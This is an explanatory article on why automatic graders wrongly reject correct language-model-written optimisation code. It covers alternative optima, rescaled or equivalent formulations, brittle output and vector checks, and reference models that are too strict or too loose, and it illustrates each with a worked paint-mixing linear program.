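# False rejections in grading model-written optimisation code: alternative optima, equivalent formulations and brittle checks

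## How optimisation code is graded and what a false rejection is

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best plan that a set of rules allows. Planners use it in supply chains, health care and air traffic management, but usually need a specialist to write the rules in a form a computer can use. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a poll by Gurobi, a company that sells optimisation software, in which 81% of its users held an advanced degree. Language models can now do much of this translation, turning a decision problem described in plain words into mathematics and the code to solve it.

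Researchers who test or train these models have to judge thousands of answers, so they use a program called a grader or verifier. For each problem, the grader typically stores a trusted result, normally one that a person worked out, and accepts answers that agree with it. Agreement is harder to define for optimisation problems than for arithmetic, because two correct answers can recommend different plans, use different equations and print different text. A grader that stores only one of them may reject the other.

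### A small problem and its vocabulary

The textbook chapter *Uniqueness of LOP Optimal Solutions* contains a problem small enough to solve by hand. The chapter gives it only as algebra, but it could be written as a word problem. A workshop mixes two paints. A litre of the first earns 2 euros and takes 4 minutes of machine time and 1 gram of pigment. A litre of the second earns 4 euros and takes 3 minutes and 2 grams. The workshop has 120 minutes and 40 grams, and it can sell at most 16 litres of the second paint. How much of each should it mix to earn the most?

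With x and y for the litres of the two paints, the problem becomes:

```
maximise    2x + 4y
subject to  4x + 3y ≤ 120    (machine time)
             x + 2y ≤ 40     (pigment)
                  y ≤ 16     (sales)
               x, y ≥ 0
```

The unknown quantities x and y are the decision variables, the inequalities are the constraints, and the expression to maximise (or, in other problems, minimise) is the objective. Together these make a formulation. Researchers also call it an optimisation model, which can be confused with the language model that wrote it.

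The feasible set is all pairs (x, y) that satisfy every constraint. On a graph, it is a five-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (30, 0), (24, 8), (8, 16) and (0, 16). The edge from (30, 0) to (24, 8) is the machine-time limit, the edge from (24, 8) to (8, 16) is the pigment limit, and the top edge lies along y = 16.

The optimal value is the best value that the objective reaches over the feasible set. Here the objective, 2x + 4y, is twice x + 2y, and the pigment constraint keeps x + 2y at or below 40, so no plan can earn more than 80. The corners (24, 8) and (8, 16) both use all the pigment and earn 80. Every point on the edge between them, such as (14, 13), also earns 80. The other three corners earn 0, 60 and 64. The problem therefore has one optimal value but infinitely many optimal solutions, called alternative optima.

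This is a linear program (LP) because the objective and constraints contain no products or powers of the variables, and x and y may be fractions. If the workshop sold paint only in full one-litre tins, x and y would have to be whole numbers, and the problem would become a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which at least some variables must be whole. The feasible set would shrink to the grid points in the region, but the optimal value would stay at 80 because nine of those points lie on the best edge.

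A solver is the program that finds the optimum. *Solving Linear Optimization Problems using Julia*, another part of the same textbook, uses one software package (JuMP) to state the variables, constraints and objective, and a separate one (HiGHS) as the solver. On the paint problem, HiGHS returns (8, 16), while the textbook's hand calculation first stops at (24, 8).

### From problem text to verdict

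According to Gurobi's *Testing*, a page of advice for users who let a language model write their optimisation code, full validation means reviewing the formulation, the code and the solution, since errors can enter at any of them. An automatic grader usually checks much less, and which correct answers it can wrongly reject depends on what it checks.

Suppose a language model reads the paint problem and decides to measure paint in units of ten litres. It writes u and v for the two amounts:

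```
maximise    20u + 40v
subject to  40u + 30v ≤ 120
            10u + 20v ≤ 40
                  10v ≤ 16
                 u, v ≥ 0
```

This is the same problem with x = 10u and y = 10v, so the formulation is correct. A grader can judge it at this stage by comparing it with a reference model, the trusted formulation for the problem. Xiao and colleagues call this model-wise evaluation. In the NL4Opt competition, an early benchmark for this task, the organisers put each formulation into a standard layout, extracted the coefficients into matrices and compared those with the reference. Here the formulation has a 40 where the reference has a 4, so the matrices do not match. Later structural methods turn each formulation into a graph, then either test whether the graphs match or count the edits needed to turn one into the other.

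A grader can also compare what two formulations mean. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) separates several questions that a single verdict of "equivalent" combines, including whether the feasible sets coincide once the variables are matched, whether the objectives rank plans in the same order, and whether the optimal values and the sets of optimal solutions agree. No one of these properties guarantees all the others. For instance, two formulations can have the same feasible set but rank plans in opposite orders, because one maximises the expression that the other minimises.

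The next step is to write the solver code, which can depart from a sound formulation, for instance by leaving out a family of constraints. *OptArgus* (2026) therefore treats the problem text, the symbolic formulation and the solver code as three separate objects. The solver then runs the code and returns a status, which records how the run ended, and, if the run succeeded, a solution and its value. For example, the run on the rescaled formulation might end with status "optimal" at u = 2.4, v = 0.8 (24 litres and 8 litres), and the code might print "Maximum profit: 80 euros".

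Six comparisons are now possible, and they do not agree about this one answer:

| What the grader compares | On file | In the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the formulation | 2x + 4y, … | 20u + 40v, … | rejects |
| Structure, entry by entry | coefficients 4, 3, 1, 2, … | coefficients 40, 30, 10, 20, … | rejects |
| Solution vector | (8, 16) | (2.4, 0.8) | rejects |
| Optimal value | 80 | 80 | accepts |
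| Solver status | optimal | optimal | accepts |
| Output format | a fixed label, then a number | a sentence with the number inside | rejects |

The solution vector (2.4, 0.8) doesn't match the stored (8, 16) because it is in different units and is a different optimum. Multiplying by ten converts it to the reference's units, but the result, (24, 8), still differs from the stored vector.

Actual graders combine several of these comparisons. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verified Answers*, describe one in enough detail to follow. Their prompt requires nine sections in a fixed order, the last of which holds Python code. The grader extracts the code, adds its own line that prints the optimal value only when the solver's status is "optimal", and runs the result for at most 30 seconds. With r for the value that comes back and v for the value on file, it accepts the answer if

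|r − v| / (|v| + 1) < 10⁻⁶.

For the paint problem v is 80, so r may differ from it by about 0.00008. The grader marks an answer incorrect if code is missing, extraction fails, the program crashes or times out, the result is not a number, or the solver reports any outcome other than "optimal". The rescaled paint answer passes, and the sentence about euros doesn't affect the grade because the grader adds its own print line. But a program that needed 31 seconds to reach 80 would time out and fail.

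In the baseline experiment of *OptiAgent* (2026), a language model reads the optimal value from the solver's log, which tolerates odd wording but adds a component that can misread. In *DCP-Bench-Open* (2025), a benchmark of scheduling, assignment and similar puzzles, Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns have the code print its solution under prescribed names and grade that solution instead of the formulation. They note that this takes some care because a problem may have more than one optimal solution. When a problem has no feasible solution, the correct result is the status "infeasible", and there is no optimal value to compare. *ORGEval* (2025) lists this among the limits of value-based grading.

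### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection occurs when the grader rejects a correct answer, and a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong one. A grader that compares coefficients falsely rejects the rescaled paint answer. A grader that compares only the optimal value, a check that papers call execution accuracy, falsely accepts an answer in which the language model leaves out the machine-time constraint. The pigment limit alone still caps earnings at 80, so the solver still returns 80, perhaps with the plan (40, 0), which needs 160 minutes on a machine that has 120.

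Both definitions depend on what counts as correct, which varies with the task. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) define an optimisation task as a description, the data, and the outputs and accuracy that the user requires. Valid answers may use different variables and even different feasible sets, but the optimal value alone is not enough when the user needs the decisions themselves. A workshop owner who wants a mixing plan has therefore received a wrong answer in (40, 0), while one who wants only the maximum profit has received the right number from a faulty formulation. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the same point about rewards in general: someone must decide what the grader is meant to measure before anyone can count its mistakes.

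False rejections also occur outside textbook cases. Zhu and Xu describe a formulation by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with five yes-or-no variables and 18 inequalities. Checking all 32 combinations of the variables confirmed that the formulation had the same feasible set as the reference, and the objective order, optimal value and optimal solutions also matched. Two simpler graders still rejected it. One compared structure, and the other compared optimal values after dropping the requirement that the variables be 0 or 1. Formulations that agree on whole numbers can differ once fractions are allowed. For example, the constraints 2w ≤ 1 and w ≤ 0 both force a yes-or-no variable w to be 0, but if w can be a fraction, the first also permits w = 0.5. When the same language model received the problem in a different wording, the structural grader accepted its answer, and the exact checks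 again found full agreement with the reference.

The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The false rejection rate is easily confused with the share of rejected answers that are correct. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a grader rejects 40 of them along with all 200 wrong answers. Its false rejection rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%, but 40 of its 240 rejected answers, about 17%, are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% proved correct. Like the 17%, that figure is a share of rejected answers, and calculating the false rejection rate would also require the number of correct answers accepted.

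"False positive" has opposite meanings in this literature. Gupta and Joshi, like most people who write about training rewards, use it for a wrong answer that earns the reward, and call a correct answer that loses it a false negative. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) build a tool that flags suspect formulations, so a false positive is a correct formulation that gets flagged. They report that a rival testing method flags 54.9% of correct formulations. In the reward-training sense, a false-positive rate of 54.9% would mean that the method accepts more than half of the wrong ones. Zhu and Xu's terms, "false rejection" and "false acceptance", avoid this ambiguity.

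A grader can also reject a correct answer because the result on file is wrong, which a better comparison rule would not fix. This is common. Xiao and colleagues had experts check popular benchmarks for errors in the problem statements or answers, and found them in at least 26.4% of the problems in NL4Opt and 54% of those in IndustryOR, a set of industrial cases. If the result on file is right, a false rejection is the fault of the checking rule, which includes how the grader extracts the answer and what format it requires.

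In a benchmark, false rejections make scores too low, and possibly unfair between language models with different habits. They matter more in training, where the grader's verdict becomes a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program computes in place of human judgement, and the language model adjusts towards whatever earns it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes how brittle matching rules in mathematics training mark many valid answers wrong, so the model loses the training signal those answers should have provided. Gupta and Joshi add a distinction that is more important here, between random and systematic errors. Among equally correct answers, random errors occur regardless of what the answer looks like, while systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, such as its format. A language model can learn to avoid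 systematic errors but not random ones.

Most of the rejections in the paint example are systematic. A grader that compares coefficients rejects every formulation in units of ten litres and rewards the one in litres. Critics of reference-based grading therefore claim that systematic false rejection rewards resemblance to the reference, so training on such verdicts teaches a language model to write what the reference's author would have written, as well as to solve the problem.

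## Alternative optima and grading against one stored solution

A grader that compares solution vectors against one stored solution rejects every other optimal solution. How often this happens depends on how many optimal solutions the problem has and which one the solver returns.

If the paint workshop sells only full one-litre tins, it has nine optimal plans, one for each even x from 8 to 24, with y = (40 − x)/2. A grader that accepts only the stored solution (8, 16) rejects the other eight correct answers.

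### Where ties come from

The paint problem has ties because its objective is parallel to a binding constraint, one that the plan uses to the limit. Both paints earn 2 euros per gram of pigment, so when pigment limits production, using it for either paint earns the same amount. Making one litre less of the second paint frees 2 grams, enough for two more litres of the first, and earnings stay at 80 euros.

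Solvers compute reduced costs, which can reveal such ties. For a variable that is currently zero, the reduced cost is the change in the objective per unit increase in that variable. At (8, 16), the unused part of the sales limit, 16 − y, is zero. Raising it to 1 moves the plan to (10, 15) and leaves earnings unchanged, so its reduced cost is zero. The workshop can continue in this direction until machine time runs out at (24, 8). Gamrath, Berthold and Salvagnin (2020) explain in *An exploratory computational analysis of dual degeneracy in mixed-integer programming* that a zero reduced cost doesn't prove that a second optimum exists. Another variable may already be at its limit and block the move, so the solver gets only a second description of the same point.

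Interchangeable items also cause false rejections. Suppose five identical machines share a list of jobs, and the best schedule gives every machine at least one job. Swapping the workloads of machines 1 and 2 changes the solution vector but makes no practical difference to the factory. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign the five workloads to the machines, and a grader that stores one of them rejects the other 119. If two machines stay idle, swapping those two changes nothing, so the count falls to 60. With ten busy machines, the count is 3,628,800.

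Gurobi's *Multiple optimal solutions* describes the belief that problems have just one solution as a common misconception among beginners. In many practical problems, a few variables largely determine the objective, and most of the others only make sure that the plan can work. The cost of a staff rota, for example, typically depends on how many people work each day, not on which people. Start times can often vary without affecting the objective too. If a five-hour job and a two-hour job run on separate machines, and both must finish as early as possible, the short job can start at hour 0, 1, 2 or 3 without delaying the overall finish.

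A problem with no objective is the extreme case, because every feasible assignment is correct. Of the 164 problems that Michailidis and colleagues collected, 54 have an objective. Some of the other 110 have a single solution, as a well-made sudoku does, but many puzzles have more than one. For example, there are two ways to place four queens on a four-by-four chessboard so that none attacks another, and they are mirror images of each other.

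Gamrath and colleagues measured how common zero reduced costs are in public collections of MILPs. They looked at each problem's relaxation, the LP left when the variables no longer have to be whole numbers, at the start of the solver's search. All but 55 of the 440 problems had at least one zero reduced cost. This is indirect evidence about grading, since a relaxation can have ties that the whole-number problem lacks, and these collections contain solver benchmarks rather than short word problems.

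Studies of programming problems measure the effect of exact comparison more directly. In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 34,757 Python problems and found that 14.57% were unsuitable for exact matching. Of these, 78.26% allow several valid outputs, and the others need a numerical tolerance. Exact matching rejected 59.01% of the trusted solutions to the unsuitable problems. The share of such problems varies between collections. In *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark of contest programming, 30 of 100 randomly selected problems needed a custom checker.

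### Why the same model can pass on one machine and fail on another

The simplex method, the classic algorithm for LPs, moves from corner to corner of the feasible set and stops when no neighbouring corner is better. If it starts the paint problem at (0, 0) and increases y first, it goes to (0, 16) and then to (8, 16), where it stops with an objective value of 80. If it increases x first, it goes to (30, 0) and then stops at (24, 8), also with 80. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the region and approach the middle of the best edge. They may then cross over to one of its corners, a step that *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases* (2020) describes as random.

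Gamrath and colleagues call the simplex method's choice among optima arbitrary and, in most cases, impossible to predict. A lexicographic pivoting rule, which fixes the order in which the method breaks ties, would make the choice predictable, but solvers rarely use one because it performs worse. For a MILP, the solver works through a sequence of relaxations, and *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) describes how a tie in one of them can change the rest of the search.

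Small differences can therefore change which optimum a solver returns. IBM warns users of its CPLEX solver that a different chip, operating system or compiler can change the rounding in intermediate calculations and lead to another optimum. The scaling of the problem, the order of its rows or columns, and the routines used to build it can have the same effect. The variables take different values, but the optimal value stays the same. Gurobi promises identical results only for the same model and parameters on the same computer with the same software version, and some settings remove even that guarantee. For example, its default method for LPs can in some cases run several algorithms concurrently, with results that vary between runs. Gurobi's *Seed* parameter sets the random-number seed, which acts as a small perturbation and typically changes the solution path.

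Even the same code may produce a different model when it is run again. Python sets have no guaranteed order, so a program that loops over one may declare its variables in a different order, as Gurobi also points out.

*Additional Optimal Solutions of LOPs using Julia*, from the textbook behind the paint problem, shows that a tiny change to the objective can change which corner a solver returns. The solver HiGHS always returns the same corner for the original problem. The textbook adds a random amount between −0.01 and 0.01 to each of the objective's coefficients, 2 and 4, and solves again. One run gives (24, 8) and, after a few more tries, another gives (8, 16). The corner (24, 8) has the better objective value whenever twice the first coefficient exceeds the second.

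The "eight of nine" in the whole-number paint problem is therefore a share of possible answers, not of submissions. If every language model's code ran on one computer with one solver and declared everything in the same order, all the correct programs might return (8, 16), and the grader would reject none. A benchmark's author could see no false rejections in testing, while a user with a newer solver could see many. The error can also be systematic in a way that matters for training, because on a fixed set-up a correct program that lists its constraints in an unlucky order fails every time.

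### When a stored vector is enough

Some published evaluations require the right solution as well as the right value. *SAC-Opt* (2025), which presents a method for correcting model-written formulations, counts an answer as correct only if the code runs, produces the optimal value and "returns the correct optimal solution". The ground truth comes from the dataset, so if that phrase means matching the dataset's own solution vector, alternative optima fail. A benchmark can store a solution without rejecting alternative optima. In *MM-OptBench*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep a reference solution for each problem but compare only the objective value on optimisation tasks.

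Comparing optimal values is even easier than comparing vectors, so comparing vectors is worthwhile only if it catches mistakes that the value misses, which it sometimes does. If code that omits the machine-time limit returns the unworkable plan (40, 0), comparing it with the stored vector exposes the mistake. But the same faulty code may instead return (8, 16), which is also among its optima, and the mistake would then go undetected.

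Vector comparison also needs no reference model, which helps when a textbook's answer key gives only a plan. With a reference model, a grader could accept any optimal plan by checking that it is feasible and earns 80.

Comparing an answer with one stored solution is valid when the optimum is unique and the answer uses the same variables and units. This is the best argument for the comparison, but it undercuts the previous argument. An answer key doesn't show whether its plan is the only optimal one, and checking that takes an optimisation model. Benchmark developers need the model only once, before release, so the requirement isn't onerous, but somebody does have to write it.

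An LP solution is unique exactly when no small step away from it stays feasible and optimal. *On Simplices with a Given Barycenter* (2024) takes an equivalent test from Mangasarian (1979). In the paint problem, adding two litres of the first paint and removing one of the second is such a step, so the solution is not unique.

A second LP can search for such a step automatically. *The Non-Substitution Theorem, Uniqueness of Solution and Convex combinations* (2024) builds on a 2017 result by Appa: the other optimal solutions are exactly the assignments that satisfy the original constraints and have the same objective value. To apply it, the author of the benchmark first turns the inequalities into equations by adding a variable for the unused part of each limit. At (8, 16) these are s₁ = 40 minutes of machine time, s₂ = 0 grams of pigment and s₃ = 0 litres of sales. The second LP then holds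 earnings at 80 and tries to raise the variables that were zero:

```
maximise    s₂ + s₃
subject to  4x + 3y + s₁ = 120
             x + 2y + s₂ = 40
                  y + s₃ = 16
            2x + 4y      = 80
            x, y, s₁, s₂, s₃ ≥ 0
```

If the first solution is a corner, it is unique exactly when this maximum is 0. Here the maximum is 8, so the first solution is not unique. The maximum occurs at (24, 8), which is another optimum.

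*On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025) gives an equivalent criterion in terms of dual values, which measure how much the optimal value would improve if a limit were one unit looser. A solution is unique exactly when it is a corner and some set of dual values is nonzero for every binding constraint and zero for all the others. At (8, 16), another gram of pigment would add 2 euros, but another litre of permitted sales would add nothing. The sales limit is binding but has a dual value of zero, so the solution isn't unique. If the second paint earned 5 euros a litre instead of 4, the dual values would be 2 and 1, and (8, 16) would be the only optimum, worth 96 euros. A grader could then safely store it.

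These tests don't carry over to whole-number problems, where dual values may carry no information about ties. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025) offers a more general principle: if an exhaustive search for alternatives finds only one point, that point is unique. With yes-or-no variables, one extra solve is enough. Suppose the stored solution is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The author of the benchmark fixes the objective at its optimal value and adds

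(1 − a) + b + (1 − c) ≥ 1,

which forces at least one variable to change. If the solver now proves that no feasible solution exists, the stored one is unique. In the whole-number paint problem, fixing earnings at 80 and requiring y ≤ 15 plays the same role, and the solver will find one of the eight other plans.

Checks that take less computation can disprove uniqueness but can't establish it. Random changes to the objective may reveal a second optimum, but even a hundred runs that return the same vector don't prove that it is the only one. An ordinary MILP run doesn't establish uniqueness either. According to Gurobi's *Finding Multiple Solutions*, its solver searches by default for one proven optimum, and the other solutions it collects depend on the path of the search.

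The simplest remedy is to drop the problems known to have ties. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excluded every programming problem that accepts several outputs. In optimisation, this would remove much of scheduling and assignment, where interchangeable machines and workers are common, and the remaining scores would measure little of a model's skill in those areas. A milder remedy is to compare only the values that are the same in every optimal solution, such as the number of people on each shift, and not their names.

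### Putting the tie-breaking rule in the problem

Problem writers can also change the question so that it has one right answer. Contest problems often permit ties instead, with wording such as "output any one of them", which *CodeContests+* (2025) uses as a signal that a problem needs its own checker. The paint problem neither permits ties nor says how to break them. Suppose it ended: "If several plans earn the most, choose the one that uses the least machine time." The plan (24, 8) takes all 120 minutes and (8, 16) takes 80. Along the edge between them, each extra litre of the second paint saves 5 minutes, so (8, 16) becomes the only correct plan, and rejecting (24, 8) is no longer a false rejection.

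A program can follow the rule in two stages, first finding the maximum of 80 and then minimising 4x + 3y while holding earnings at 80. A common shortcut is to subtract a small penalty in a single objective, for example 2x + 4y − 0.001(4x + 3y). This also gives (8, 16), but the solver reports 79.92 instead of 80, so a grader that also compares objective values would reject the answer unless the program recalculates the earnings.

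The rule has to break every tie. For the five machines, an author could require machine 1 to take the lowest-numbered job, machine 2 the lowest-numbered job that machine 1 doesn't have, and so on. That leaves one of the 120 labelings, but it doesn't choose between two schedules that group the jobs differently and finish at the same time. The problem text also has to state the rule, because the language model can't see a preference that exists only in the reference solution, and a grader that enforces such a preference rejects correct answers. Even a clearly stated rule adds a second task, and a language model that can plan the workshop's production may fail on the tie-break.

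### Votes for the most common solution

Alternative optima also cause trouble before grading, when a system generates several programs for one problem and has to choose between them. Michailidis and colleagues sample ten programs, run them all, and select the first one that produced the most frequent solution. Their grader accepts any optimal solution, but the selection step counts different optima as different solutions.

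Suppose six of ten programs for the paint problem are correct. Two return (8, 16), two return (24, 8), one returns (14, 13) and one returns (10, 15). Three others omit the pigment limit and all return (18, 16), the only optimum of that faulty formulation, and one crashes. In a vote on plans, the wrong plan wins with three votes, although twice as many programs are correct. In a vote on optimal values, which Li and Hai call the standard selection heuristic, 80 gets six votes and 100 gets three. But a program that omits the machine-time limit would also return 80 and be counted with the correct programs.

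In practice, the votes probably split less than this, because similar programs that run on the same solver often reach the same optimum. Sampling with a vote raised accuracy by more than 10% for all five language models that Michailidis and colleagues tested, so any votes lost to ties did not cancel the benefit. The risk is highest for problems with interchangeable machines, where six correct programs could return the same schedule with the machines labeled in six different ways. Sorting the machines by their lowest-numbered job before counting would make those six answers identical.

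## Checking a returned solution in a trusted reference model

Checking plans in a reference model avoids the false rejections that alternative optima cause, but it takes more preparation than storing one plan or one number. A flaw in that preparation can make the grader reject correct answers.

### The procedure

Suppose a language model has written code for the paint problem, and the benchmark's author has a vetted formulation in x and y. The grader then works through these steps:

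1. Run the generated code and read the solution that it prints, here x = 24 and y = 8.
2. Translate the solution into the reference's variables. These values need no change, but an answer of 2.4 and 0.8 in units of ten litres would need multiplying by ten.
3. Test every reference constraint. The plan uses 4 × 24 + 3 × 8 = 120 minutes of 120 and 24 + 2 × 8 = 40 grams of 40. It sells 8 litres of the second paint, below the limit of 16, and neither amount is negative.
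4. Recompute the objective from the plan: 2 × 24 + 4 × 8 = 80.
5. Compare the result with the optimal value of the reference model, also 80, and accept the answer.

The same steps give these verdicts on other plans:

| Plan (x, y) | Machine time (≤ 120) | Pigment (≤ 40) | Sales (≤ 16) | Earnings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 8) | 120 | 40 | 8 | 80 | accepts |
| (14, 13) | 95 | 40 | 13 | 80 | accepts |
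| (40, 0) | 160 | 40 | 0 | 80 | rejects: too much machine time |
| (0, 20) | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 | rejects: too many sales |
| (20, 5) | 95 | 30 | 5 | 60 | rejects: earns less than 80 |

A check against a stored vector of (8, 16) would wrongly reject the first two plans, and a check against a stored value of 80 would wrongly accept the third and fourth.

Michailidis and colleagues use this check in DCP-Bench-Open and call the resulting score solution-level accuracy. For a solution a and a reference model C, the answer is correct if

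a ∈ Sol(C) and f(a) = f\*(C),

where Sol(C) is the reference's feasible set, f is its objective and f\* is its optimal value. For a problem without an objective, only the first condition applies. The accuracy is the share of the 164 problems with a correct answer.

Michailidis and colleagues considered two alternatives to solution-level accuracy from earlier work. Constraint-level accuracy scores the generated constraints against those in the reference, and model-level accuracy scores the formulation as a whole. Both require matching the decision variables of the two formulations, which is hard to do automatically because the formulations may represent the problem differently. To place queens on a chessboard, for example, one formulation may use a variable for the queen's column in each row, while another uses a yes-or-no variable for each square. Solution-level accuracy still needs a translation,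 but only of a single solution. It also works with any modelling language whose code can print a solution, so the researchers could compare two Python libraries, CPMpy and OR-Tools, with MiniZinc, a specialised language.

### Answers without code, and rewritten models

The check doesn't depend on how the solution was produced. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on writing the solution directly, with no code and no solver. Its 200 tasks cover ten areas, such as vehicle routing and shift scheduling, and a program checks each answer against every constraint. The best of six models gave a feasible answer in 65.0% of tasks, and no model gave an answer that was both feasible and within a small tolerance of the optimum in more than 30.5%.

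Their program also recomputes the objective from the decisions and ignores the total that the language model reports. For each model, between 20 and 34 of the 200 answers included a total that differed from the true one. In one of them, GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct assignment but a total 2.3 times too high, and a grader that relied on the reported total would have rejected the answer.

Recomputing the objective also avoids falsely rejecting generated code that breaks ties with a small penalty, since the penalty makes the solver's reported value slightly less than the plan earns.

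*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (Voboril and Szeider, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite a working constraint model so that the solver finds better solutions within a time limit. It checks each rewrite by solution injection. The program runs the rewritten model, then adds equations to the original model that fix the original's output variables to the values in the returned solution. The rewrite passes if the original model is still feasible. A separate run of the original shows whether the new objective value is better or worse.

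They ran the procedure ten times on each of 15 problems and tested each of the 150 final models on ten sets of data. Of the 1,500 tests, 1,490 returned a solution, and injection rejected none of these solutions. By an automated, approximate count, 61 of the 150 models contained symmetry-breaking constraints, and 27 represented the decisions with different variables. A grader that compared coefficients would have rejected most or all of those models.

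This is good evidence that the check tolerates reformulation, though the test was easier than grading answers to a word problem. Every rewrite had to return the original's variables in the original order, so the solutions didn't need translating. The language model had also used the same check on three smaller datasets before it chose its final model.

Injection did reject some earlier attempts in four of the 150 runs. Voboril and Szeider describe one in which the task was to select a fixed number of items to maximise the sum of the distances between them. The rewritten model had a 0-1 variable for each pair of items and counted the pair's distance when that variable was 1. The language model dropped the constraint that forced the variable to 1 when both items were selected, on the grounds that the solver would set it to 1 anyway because every distance is positive and the sum is being maximised.

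That holds at the optimum, but the solver ran out of time before reaching it. Suppose it had selected items A and C, which are 4 apart, but left their pair variable at 0 and so reported a total of 0. Injection fixes both the selection and the total, and the original model has no solution with A and C selected and a total of 0.

Whether this was a false rejection depends on what the check is for. The selection was feasible, and the rewritten model had the right optimal value. If the program had injected only the selection, the original model would have computed the correct total of 4. But Voboril and Szeider compare models by the totals they reach in limited time, so a model that reports the wrong total is unsuitable for their comparison. A benchmark that requires only the items should not inject the reported total.

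### References that are too strict

The check is only as accurate as the reference model. If the reference contains a constraint that the problem text doesn't, the grader rejects correct answers that violate that constraint.

Symmetry-breaking constraints are a common cause, because experts add them to make a model run faster. Suppose a factory has two identical machines and three jobs, which take 5, 4 and 3 hours. The task is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The best plan puts the five-hour job on one machine and the other two jobs on the other, so everything is done after 7 hours. The reference's author, who knows that the machines are interchangeable, adds a constraint:

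hours on machine 1 ≥ hours on machine 2.

The reference still finds the optimal value of 7, with the two shorter jobs on machine 1. But if a language model's code puts the five-hour job on machine 1, the grader compares 5 with 7 and rejects an optimal plan for breaking a constraint. With five busy machines in a strict order, the reference would accept only one of the 120 ways to label them, so checking against it would be no better than comparing the solution with a stored vector.

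This kind of mistake, such as imposing an order on identical machines, is hard to notice because the optimal value stays the same. By contrast, if a reference for the paint problem wrongly limited the first paint to 5 litres, its optimal value would be 74. A correct answer would then appear to beat the optimum, and the author would have a reason to look for an error.

Michailidis and colleagues found over-constrained references in their 101-problem benchmark, CP-Bench. They corrected these by hand when they expanded the benchmark into DCP-Bench-Open, along with some problem descriptions that left out necessary information. Their paper doesn't name the affected problems but refers readers to the CP-Bench code repository. The average number of constraints per problem fell from 84.76 to 69.48 between the two versions. They attribute the drop to the corrections, although the new version also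 added 63 problems.

Even a few such references can distort the results of a strong language model. In one experiment, gpt-5.1 solved about 91% of the problems and failed on 15. One failure was a crash and another was a formatting error. In the other 13, the code ran but gave a wrong solution or none. If three of those 13 answers had actually been correct, but were rejected because the reference was over-constrained, false rejections would have made up almost a quarter of the apparent modelling errors. For a model that failed on 80 problems, the same three false rejections would make little difference.

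Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, similarly removed symmetry-breaking constraints from the references for a benchmark of 100 problems, along with any other constraints that the requirements didn't imply. A benchmark writer can instead add the missing rule to the problem text, but then the language model has to follow a rule that doesn't matter to the user. A third option is to keep two versions of the reference. The version with symmetry breaking keeps at least one optimum, so it can be used to compute the optimal value quickly, and the version without it can be used to test the submitted plan.

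Symmetry breaking in the submitted code does not cause false rejections. If the language model adds the order on machines, the solver returns an optimal plan that respects it, and a reference model without symmetry-breaking constraints accepts any such plan.

A reference can also be too strict about the values that variables may take. If the paint reference requires whole litres but the text allows fractions, the grader rejects the plan (14.5, 12.75), which earns 80 and satisfies every limit. The optimal value is 80 with or without fractions, so checking it again doesn't reveal the error in the reference.

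### References that are too loose

A constraint missing from the reference model of an optimisation problem can cause false rejections, because the reference may have a better optimum than the real problem allows. If the problem has no objective, a missing constraint can only make the grader more lenient.

Suppose the paint reference omits the pigment limit. It then finds an optimum of 100 at (18, 16), a plan that needs 50 grams of pigment. The correct answer (24, 8) satisfies the remaining constraints but earns only 80, so the grader marks it as suboptimal, as it would every other correct answer.

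One result in *ConstraintBench* may partly reflect this. In its facility location tasks, a company decides which depots to open and which customers each one serves. Of 120 answers, 102 were feasible, but none came close enough to the reference optimum to count as optimal. The nearest was 0.8% away, and the median gap was 9.41%. Tso and colleagues attribute the gaps to rules of thumb that language models seem to follow, such as opening cheap depots and assigning customers to nearby ones.

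But the formulation in their paper lets several depots share one customer's demand, while their sample task requires exactly one depot per customer. If the reference solver could split a customer's demand, its optimum could be cheaper than any plan the task allowed. This would matter only where depots were nearly full, since splitting a customer's demand saves nothing when the cheapest depot has room. The printed formulation may also be a simplified version of the one they ran. The median gap is so wide that poor plans probably explain most of it, but the reference is still worth checking because all six language models scored zero.

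Having a language model write checks from the problem text avoids the slow work of vetting a reference, but these checks can reject correct solutions. To measure how often this happens, Song and Cohen asked five language models to write three checking programs for each problem, then ran the programs on the benchmark's reference solutions. Claude Sonnet 4's programs had the lowest rejection rate, at 14.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's had the highest, at 26.0%. When the language models instead read the reference model and judged whether it matched the problem, they wrongly found fault in 28.3% to 73.0% of cases.

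### Translating the answer

DCP-Bench-Open prescribes what a solution must print, so the grader can assign the printed values directly to the reference model's variables. This is simple and avoids translation errors. But the required output reveals how the author represented the problem, which makes a similar formulation the easiest to write.

Song and Cohen use the n-queens puzzle to explain the problem. The goal is to place n queens on an n-by-n board with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. Their reference model has one variable per row, qᵢ, which gives the column of the queen in row i. Requiring output in this form steers language models towards the same variables. It also makes the task easier, because a formulation with one number per row cannot put two queens in the same row.

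They therefore suggest asking for something closer to a picture of the board: a grid B in which Bᵢⱼ is 1 if there is a queen in row i and column j, and 0 otherwise. The grader converts the grid into the reference's variables with

qᵢ = 1·Bᵢ₁ + 2·Bᵢ₂ + … + n·Bᵢₙ.

For example, if the only queen in row 1 is in column 2, then q₁ = 2. A language model's code can use either representation internally, as long as it prints the grid.

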